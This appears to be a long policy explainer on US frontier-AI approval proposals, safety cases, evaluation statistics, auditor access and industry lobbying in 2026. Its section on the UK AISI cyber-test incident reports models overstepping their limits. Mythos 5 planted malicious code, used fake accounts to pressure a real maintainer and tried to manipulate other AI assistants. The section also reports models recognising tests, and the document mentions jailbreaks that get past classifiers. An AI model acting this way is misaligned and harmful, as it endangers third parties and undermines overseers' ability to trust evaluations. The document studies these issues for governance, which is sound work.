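Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over whatever the department asked for, including code, training data and weights. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its model and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation.

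The bill would make release depend on taking part in the tests, not on passing them, so it falls short of approval regulation. A developer that cooperated fully could still release its model after a terrible result. Officials could perhaps delay the release by repeatedly asking for more information, but a court might not allow that for long.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act would both let officials refuse a release outright. Under Schiff's bill, a developer would have to wait even if officials did nothing. Trahan's bill sets no binding safety standards, which makes it more flexible but might give courts little to check a refusal against. In August, the Center for American Progress welcomed Trahan's bill and a separate AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at a proper framework.

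The Center wants a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Congress would have to pass a new law to override a restriction, and the president could veto it, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote.

None of these proposals has become law. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in mid-September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Senator John Kennedy was preparing a "kill switch" bill. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), senators said that none of the bills was moving.

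Kennedy tried to pass his bill in the Senate on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. Rand Paul objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). On 29 September a single Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner in the same way. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A bill blocked this way can still pass, but it needs time on the Senate floor, which party leaders control. A single objection doesn't show how many senators oppose the bill.

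*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks on a bipartisan Senate bill had also stalled by then. By December there was at least a bipartisan discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

### Asking a judge to stop development

Some groups have gone to court instead of waiting for Congress. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court order to stop further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own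 leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

California's unfair competition law is broad, and it lets judges order a company to stop a practice. But since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property. The state's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test if it spent resources responding to the practice. Even then, a complete halt seems unlikely, because the nonprofits would have to persuade a judge to stop work across an industry over a harm that hasn't happened yet, when the legislature has chosen to require disclosure instead.

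A narrower order is easier to imagine. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A judge could grant that request without imposing a permanent ban, but would have to decide which guardrails were good enough and what evidence OpenAI must provide that they worked.

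## What evidence could show that a system is safe enough to approve?

Regulators of oil platforms and nuclear plants often deal with the same problem by asking the operator for a safety case. For AI, UK AISI defines this as a structured argument that a system is safe to train or use in specified circumstances. The developer breaks a large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see how much of the argument fails if one piece of evidence is wrong.

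Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore platforms after Piper Alpha exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. They don't always work. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the hazard, and an official review found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI developer with a launch date could easily make the same assumption about its system.

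### Four arguments for safety

A developer can argue that its system cannot cause a given harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, that the system would not cause it even if it could, or that society could absorb it.

The simplest argument for approving a system is that it lacks the ability to cause serious harm. If a model can't find serious software flaws, for example, it hardly matters whether someone gets past its safeguards. UK AISI published a template in 2024 for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber abilities. But this argument fails almost by definition as systems approach AGI level, because a system that matches skilled people at most intellectual tasks will also match them at many harmful ones. Mythos and Astra had already reached that point in cybersecurity by 2026.

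The developer can then rely on safeguards such as refusals, classifiers and monitoring. This argument can still hold as the system becomes more capable, but anyone who bypasses the safeguards gets access to a more dangerous one. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Safeguards may also have to restrain the system itself if it starts doing something nobody asked for, and a more capable system will probably be better at evading a monitor.

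As these two arguments weaken, the case depends more on what the system would choose to do. This matters most for an AGI-level system that works for days without supervision and has access to other people's computers. An argument about the system's choices is also the hardest to support, because a system may behave well in a test only because it recognises that it is being tested.

The argument that society is prepared for the harms a system could cause depends least on evidence about the model. Officials can check whether hospitals have installed software updates without knowing how a developer trained its system. Society's defences may improve for a while if defenders get new tools before attackers do, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. But a developer can't promise that other people will be ready, and some harms would spread faster than anyone could respond.

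### A safety case for one risk

Suppose Northlight wants to release Heron to the public while keeping the advanced biology functions for vetted laboratories. It has to show that the public version won't noticeably raise the chance of a novice making a dangerous virus. A very short safety case might look like this:

| Step | Type of argument | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Most novices would fail even with Heron's full help (**weakest step**) | Inability | Laboratory trials | The trials used older models |
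| 2. Heron refuses dangerous requests, and classifiers catch most of the rest | Safeguards | Attacks by expert testers | Somebody may find a bypass that the testers missed |
| 3. Northlight spots and bans people who keep trying | Safeguards | Exercises with fake malicious users | A user can spread requests over several accounts |
| 4. Companies that sell DNA check their orders | Society | Audits of those companies | Some sellers may not check |

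What the system would choose matters less here, because a person supplies the bad intention.

The steps may also back one another up less than they seem to, because a request disguised well enough to fool the classifiers may fool the monitoring as well. If steps 2, 3 and 4 each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all three fail together once in 1,000 attempts. If step 3 fails whenever step 2 does, and step 4 still fails independently, all three fail together once in 100 attempts.

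Step 1 is the weakest because each new model can make the old evidence obsolete, and collecting new evidence is slow. The best public evidence is a randomised trial that ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They gave 76 of them internet access without AI, and the other 77 internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested the models' ability and not their safeguards.

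Participants worked alone with a harmless laboratory virus on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If AI had truly doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

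There were also signs that AI helped. Among people using it, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and AI users had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though it may have had no effect.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The newest model in the trial, Claude Opus 4.1, arrived in the final week, and Heron would be far more capable. Northlight could cite the trial as evidence that laboratory work is difficult for beginners, but not that Heron wouldn't help them.

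### How much does a clean test prove?

Most safety evidence comes from running a system many times and counting failures. Suppose that the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. A higher failure rate would produce so clean a record less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

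p ≈ 3 / n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand trials without a failure therefore allow a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day for a system used a million times a day. The true rate might be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show it. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million trials without a failure. A single failure in the first thousand trials would raise the bound to about 0.47%, or 4,700 failures a day.

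Whether 3,000 failures a day is acceptable depends on how harmful the failures are. A regulator might tolerate 3,000 rude answers, but not 3,000 answers that would help someone make a pathogen.

Tests give less assurance than the formula suggests. A thousand rewordings of one question aren't independent trials, and if they amount to only 100 different situations, the bound is 3%. The formula also assumes that users behave like the testers, but attackers search for failures and share the ones they find. Amazon got past Fable 5's classifiers within days of launch, despite the earlier testing.

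Test conditions can also differ from real use. Evaluators usually limit how much computing a model may use on each task, and UK AISI found that raising the limit changes which tasks a model can solve. A developer could honestly pass an inability test, then sell the system to a customer who uses ten times as much computing on each attempt. UK AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score doesn't always mean a model has the skill being tested.

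### What happened in UK AISI's own test

The clearest recent example of these problems comes from UK AISI, a government tester. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, giving them internet access and switching off some safety filters, to find out what they can do.

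The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI reviewed 122 runs and found that a model had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

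In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that a real person maintained. It created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The maintainer didn't accept the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated for UK AISI whether this was an honest mistake. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the maintainer.

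After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section that said DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. So a regulator can't learn much about how a model will behave by asking it.

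In a second experiment, eight models faced 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and read the models' written reasoning to see why they stopped when they did.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
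| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have clean records, but these support different arguments. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, which is evidence of an inability that a more capable successor might not share. Opus 5.5's result is better evidence about what it would choose to do, but the number of runs limits how much it can show. Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% suggests about 300 runs, and by the rule of three, 300 clean runs would still allow a failure rate of up to 1%.

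The larger doubt is whether the models detected that they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra labeled its tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs, so its 32% may not reliably predict what it would do on the real internet. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. It came up much more often with newer Anthropic models, which also attacked much less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or test recognition explains the improvement.

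Järviniemi and colleagues can't settle the question, partly because they had little information about how the companies trained the models, relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not be a faithful record, and tested only cybersecurity tasks. Still, they recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated. That is sensible, since Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated. A regulator should count bad behaviour in a test heavily against approval and give good behaviour less weight if the model may have recognised the test.

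### Abilities are getting harder to measure

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

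In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the interval was so wide because models could already do nearly all of the benchmark's tasks. A regulator with a 40-hour threshold, for example, couldn't have told whether the model was above or below it.

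Harder tests cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. The tests also have to be hard enough for the better models that will exist by the time they are finished. At METR's doubling rate, models' time horizons would more than triple during six months of work on a new benchmark.

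Some abilities can't be tested with tasks that a computer can score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that models still have weaknesses, but finding them took human judgement, and a regulator would need to keep paying experts to provide it.

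The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every set of assumptions. But systematic errors in the human completion times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anything from about 12 to 62 hours. That is precise enough for forecasting, but it makes an approval rule hard to apply, because regulators have to decide whether a particular model exceeds a threshold.

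### What can outside testers inspect?

UK AISI gets far more access than an ordinary customer. It has tested companies' internal monitoring systems, and in the Mythos 5 investigation its researchers could read every model's full written reasoning and run the models without their cyber classifiers. They lacked important information about training, however. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 too much for finishing tasks, but they had no way to check.

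CAISI's access is less well documented. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it worked with UK AISI to test OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The two institutes also jointly tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 in 2026, and CAISI tested both sets of safeguards for Fable 5. For closed models, both institutes depend largely on what developers agree to show them.

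Companies sometimes give independent evaluators information that the public can't see. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI let METR use GPT-5's reasoning to look for deliberate underperformance before the model's release, and answered an "assurance checklist" intended to show that the results weren't misleading. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied confidential evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had affected them, but readers can't check most of the reasoning. A regulator could read the full version, though the public would then have to trust the regulator.

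Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to make clear how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** is the best that auditors do today. They rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and covers risks across the whole company.
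- **AAL-3** takes less for granted and examines more of the company's systems and procedures. Auditors can't yet do this.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. This isn't feasible yet either.

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. An AAL-1 audit could show that a model passed certain tests, but the auditors would still be trusting the developer not to have hidden a worse result, which is a lot of trust to place in the developer of an AGI-level system.

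Even full access is of little use if there is too much evidence for anyone to read. After some of its models had broken into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that needed a closer look. A government office with a few dozen staff would also have to use AI to review that many transcripts, and would need some way to know that the AI reviewer was reliable.

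### Is 30 days long enough?

In a month, testers can run an existing cyber benchmark, repeat some of the developer's tests and try hard to break the safeguards. They could also run three million short trials, at 100,000 a day. Thirty days is probably enough to answer a narrow question that testers have prepared for, such as whether a model passes the American cyber threshold.

Investigating a surprise isn't enough. UK AISI published its explanation of the July incident on 23 October, 87 days after detecting it, and some of the causes were still uncertain. The biology trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and another six months to be published, and by then companies had released newer models. Testers also couldn't run millions of long agent tasks in a month at a reasonable cost.

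Starting tests earlier would help more than extending the deadline. Testers could examine versions of a model during training, as Salvador's scheme allows, and keep human trials running so that each new model can be added to a trial already under way. The developer could submit its safety case before the 30 days begin. Testing also has to continue after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

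### Better evidence than the alternative

Supporters of approval can reply that the evidence doesn't have to be conclusive. Without a regulator, the person who decides whether to release the system usually works for the company selling it and relies on much the same tests. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a test that missed a fifth of unsafe systems still gave a better result than releasing or banning every system. An outside reviewer also has a reason to look for the weakest step in a safety case, which the developer has an incentive to overlook.

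This is a good argument for requiring a review, but it doesn't mean reviews will often justify approval. The approval threshold gets stricter as the possible harm grows, and for the worst harms it may be too strict for any current test to show that a system meets it. A regulator would then have to refuse the release or approve a more limited one. Official approval could also make customers and other governments less careful.

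A regulator can get better evidence by first approving a limited deployment. Suppose it limits Heron to 10,000 uses a day. A failure rate of 0.3% would then mean at most 30 failures a day, instead of 3,000 at a million uses. Ten days without a failure would provide 100,000 clean trials with real users and lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.003%, or 30 failures a day at a million uses. The regulator could then raise the limit. But this works only if Northlight can detect the failures, the first users resemble the later ones, and no single failure would be catastrophic.

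## How have developers tried to win over regulators?

Developers supply much of the evidence, so a company that officials trust can expect an easier approval. Developers have worked to earn that trust since at least 2019, and they have also spent heavily to influence what officials are allowed to require of them.

### Asking for regulation

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI systems. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reports that he suggested an American or global agency to issue the licences. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before deployment, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. He proposed the licences for future systems closer to AGI and didn't think the models of 2023 needed them.

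The senators liked this. When John Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run such a scheme, Altman offered to send recommendations. The law firm Pillsbury names Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among those who supported a federal AI agency. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* was more cynical, calling it a smart manoeuvre to welcome rules that were coming anyway and help shape them.

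Six days later, in *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and colleagues proposed an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The new authority could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how widely companies deployed their systems. Companies would start by voluntarily adopting some of the rules it was likely to set. Models below a high threshold would need no licence or audit. OpenAI's products in 2023 fell below that threshold, so the proposal would have placed very little burden on the company at the time.

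By May 2025 Altman's message had changed. At another Senate hearing, on how to win the AI race, he said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before release (Tech Brew, *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*, 2025). Executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave also asked for light regulation, and Lima-Strong (2025) noted the shift in some of the industry's leaders in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. He is probably right, since Republicans had taken over the Senate and the White House, and OpenAI had far more revenue to lose from a delay.

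In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal law. The two plans disagree on whether the government should be able to stop a release:

| | OpenAI, 2 June | Anthropic, 10 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | CAISI, before public release | The developer, with an independent evaluator reviewing its risk assessments |
| Can anyone stop a release? | No. CAISI recommends changes and the developer decides | Yes. An agency could act on listed violations, perhaps only through a court |
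| What if the evaluation isn't finished? | After a deadline, the developer may release without penalty | The agency could bar further models until it is |
| What happens to state laws? | Federal law replaces those on the same risks | They stay, unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as Anthropic's plan |

OpenAI's plan would make testing compulsory, which goes further than Trump's executive order of the same week. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that developers could deploy if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests giving CAISI a time-limited extension instead. OpenAI would also make developers publish CAISI's findings and their own response, and would keep them liable for severe harm. Khan thinks these measures could work for most risks but not for a catastrophe, which no lawsuit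 can undo. She does see a benefit in OpenAI's design, which avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its users.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would apply only to developers that have trained models using more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. An agency could fine them, bar their next models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already on sale. Khan compares this plan to the FAA, but it would let developers release a model without waiting for approval.

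The plan also lists possible limits on the agency. It might have to sue instead of acting directly, treat equally capable models alike, and act only on listed violations rather than its own view of the risk. Two days after Anthropic published the plan, Lutnick stopped Fable 5 under a law with none of these limits. He probably couldn't have stopped it under the strictest version of the plan, because no evaluator had publicly reported that Fable 5 posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic may sincerely want the government to be able to stop dangerous models, but the power it proposed would have been hard to use against Anthropic's own models.

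### Pledges

Voluntary commitments take less time than laws, and companies can help write the terms. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made such commitments at the White House. They promised to test models inside and outside the company before release, protect unreleased weights, report their models' limits and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September. xAI, which Elon Musk had announced nine days before the first signing, was in neither group.

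Developers made their most demanding pledge at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risk below that level. This was close to an approval rule, except that each company would set its own threshold and judge its own models.

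Later pledges were less demanding. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 came six weeks after the White House's Joint Commitment. Six countries and ten companies signed it, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but without deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the US government did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

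Companies have also used their pledges to argue about legislation. OpenAI's June plan listed the White House commitments and the EU Code among the "building blocks" of an existing safety system. Khan replies that these texts don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so most of the work of turning them into law would remain.

### Opening models to government testers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, and CAISI signed agreements with more companies in 2026. Besides goodwill, developers gain access to government testers who know things about foreign hackers and weapons that companies don't, and they can tell customers that officials have examined their models.

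Developers can also influence how the testing works. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes ten weeks of close work with the White House, Treasury, Commerce and national security agencies while officials were developing the approach in the June executive order. Anthropic presents this as cooperation, and officials could hardly have designed a review of frontier models without talking to the people who build them. But it meant that a company helped shape the review its own models would face. Khan sees the same problem in OpenAI's plan, under which CAISI would develop its test methods with developers, and proposes that CAISI publish its methods and keep the final say over them.

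Within days of the order, OpenAI said it would take part in the voluntary review (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI Will Let The US Government Review Its AI Models Before Release*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called compulsory approval disastrous a year earlier, but he soon became one of the review's most useful advocates. In July, after the delay to GPT-5.6, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) notes that he didn't specify the changes.

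On 2 September, the day before OpenAI launched Astra, Lutnick interviewed Altman at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. Altman called the review of Astra a "productive process" and said that working closely with governments would matter more as AI improved, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI reported many changes to GPT-5.6 and no requested changes to Astra, but presented both reviews as a success. Outsiders can't tell whether either review made a model safer, because the testers haven't published an account.

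### Holding models back

A company gives up something more tangible when it delays its own product, as OpenAI did in February 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a small version, with about 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August. OpenAI published the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

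Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2. They complained that the company had won publicity by calling its work too dangerous to share, while making that work harder for others to check. OpenAI replied that withholding the model was partly an experiment in responsible publication, meant to set a precedent before the stakes were higher. OpenAI couldn't have known in February that GPT-2 would turn out to be fairly harmless, and it could never have recalled the weights after releasing them, so the outcome doesn't settle the argument.

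No government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, when Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners, officials wanted to help design restricted releases. Unlike GPT-2, Mythos could break into well-protected systems. Critics can still complain, as they did in 2019, that the restriction is marketing, since announcing a model too powerful for the public is a good way to sell it to banks and armies.

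Other developers have a more mixed history. Google kept its LaMDA chatbot from the general public for almost two years, partly to protect its reputation, but opened a LaMDA-based chatbot to the public within four months of ChatGPT's launch. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023. Someone leaked the weights about a week later, and that July Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download. Meta argued that open release lets many more people find and fix flaws.

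In its June plan, OpenAI argues that compulsory testing shouldn't discourage "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing versions one after another and learning from how people use them. The plan would exempt small updates from new tests, which is reasonable if the law defines "small" carefully. Otherwise, a company could make a series of small updates that add up to a model very different from the one tested.

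### Telling governments first

Developers sometimes learn about a danger before any official does. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they told the US government first. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

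Outsiders have some evidence that the warning was useful in this case. Three days before the announcement, the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to switch to newer encryption immediately. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The developer also gave the warning before publishing, which suggests that it wanted more than publicity.

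But when developers tell a government first, it is usually the US government. Anthropic promised in June to share its threat reports with American officials before publication, whereas the EU learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a blog post. Early warnings also give a company regular private contact with the people who may later decide whether to stop its products. This contact is hard to avoid, and officials need the information, but it gives large developers access that their critics don't have.

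### Lobbying in Washington

American law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The figures for April to June 2026 come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by a group that campaigns against money in politics:

| Company | Spending, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
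| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |
| X, the social network linked to xAI | $190,000 |

Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists and Meta for 86, though much of their work concerns matters other than frontier models, such as privacy and child safety. The AI laboratories spend less, but their budgets are growing faster. Anthropic spent over $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, more than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic, the company that most wants regulation, was already outspending OpenAI before the export controls gave it an urgent reason to lobby. In the first quarter it spent $1.6 million to OpenAI's $1 million (Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying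 quarter* (2026)).

Meta again spent the most on lobbying of the big technology companies between July and September, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than the previous quarter. That would put the previous quarter at about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to only $4.4 million. The two groups must be counting differently, so the growth rates are safer to use than the totals. Estimates for Google also differ, with Issue One reporting $5.3 million and Axios $3.57 million.

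The filings list the subjects that lobbyists discussed, but companies don't have to disclose which side they took. In the spring, Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met officials at the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments. OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. Readers have to look for each company's positions in its letters and public statements, which may differ from what it requested in private.

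### Former officials and one-dollar chatbots

Companies also hire people governments already know. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, on its board in 2024 and later hired George Osborne, a former British finance minister, to work with governments abroad. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, was a senior aide to President George W. Bush, and Kaplan's predecessor, Nick Clegg, had been Britain's deputy prime minister. Anthropic took on the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak as an adviser in 2025. In 2026 it announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar would become its first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, had helped lead the expert report that influenced SB 53.

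Such people can explain to engineers what a regulator needs and get meetings that others can't. Staff also move the other way. Khan expects any competent testing agency to hire from the laboratories, because few other people have the skills. He criticises OpenAI's plan for leaving out conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods. Anthropic's plan suggests cooling-off periods for independent evaluators.

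Developers have also used low prices to get their products into government. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 for a year. Google then charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI 42 cents for 18 months. Meta's Llama was already free. The companies said they wanted to help public servants work better. An agency that builds its work around one chatbot will find it harder to switch later, and officials who use a product every day may also come to trust it. Even so, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products about six months after the $1 offer.

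### The midterm elections

The AI industry spent much more on elections than on lobbying. AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. For comparison, Khan estimates that a draft House bill would give CAISI about $100 million a year.

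The money supported both sides. Leading the Future, whose backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants a single national policy and opposes separate state rules. Super PACs like this one aim to block state AI laws and punish the politicians who push them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Meta set up its own super PACs, including one for California, and pledged "tens of millions of dollars" (Issue One, 2025). Anthropic, by contrast, gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stricter rules.

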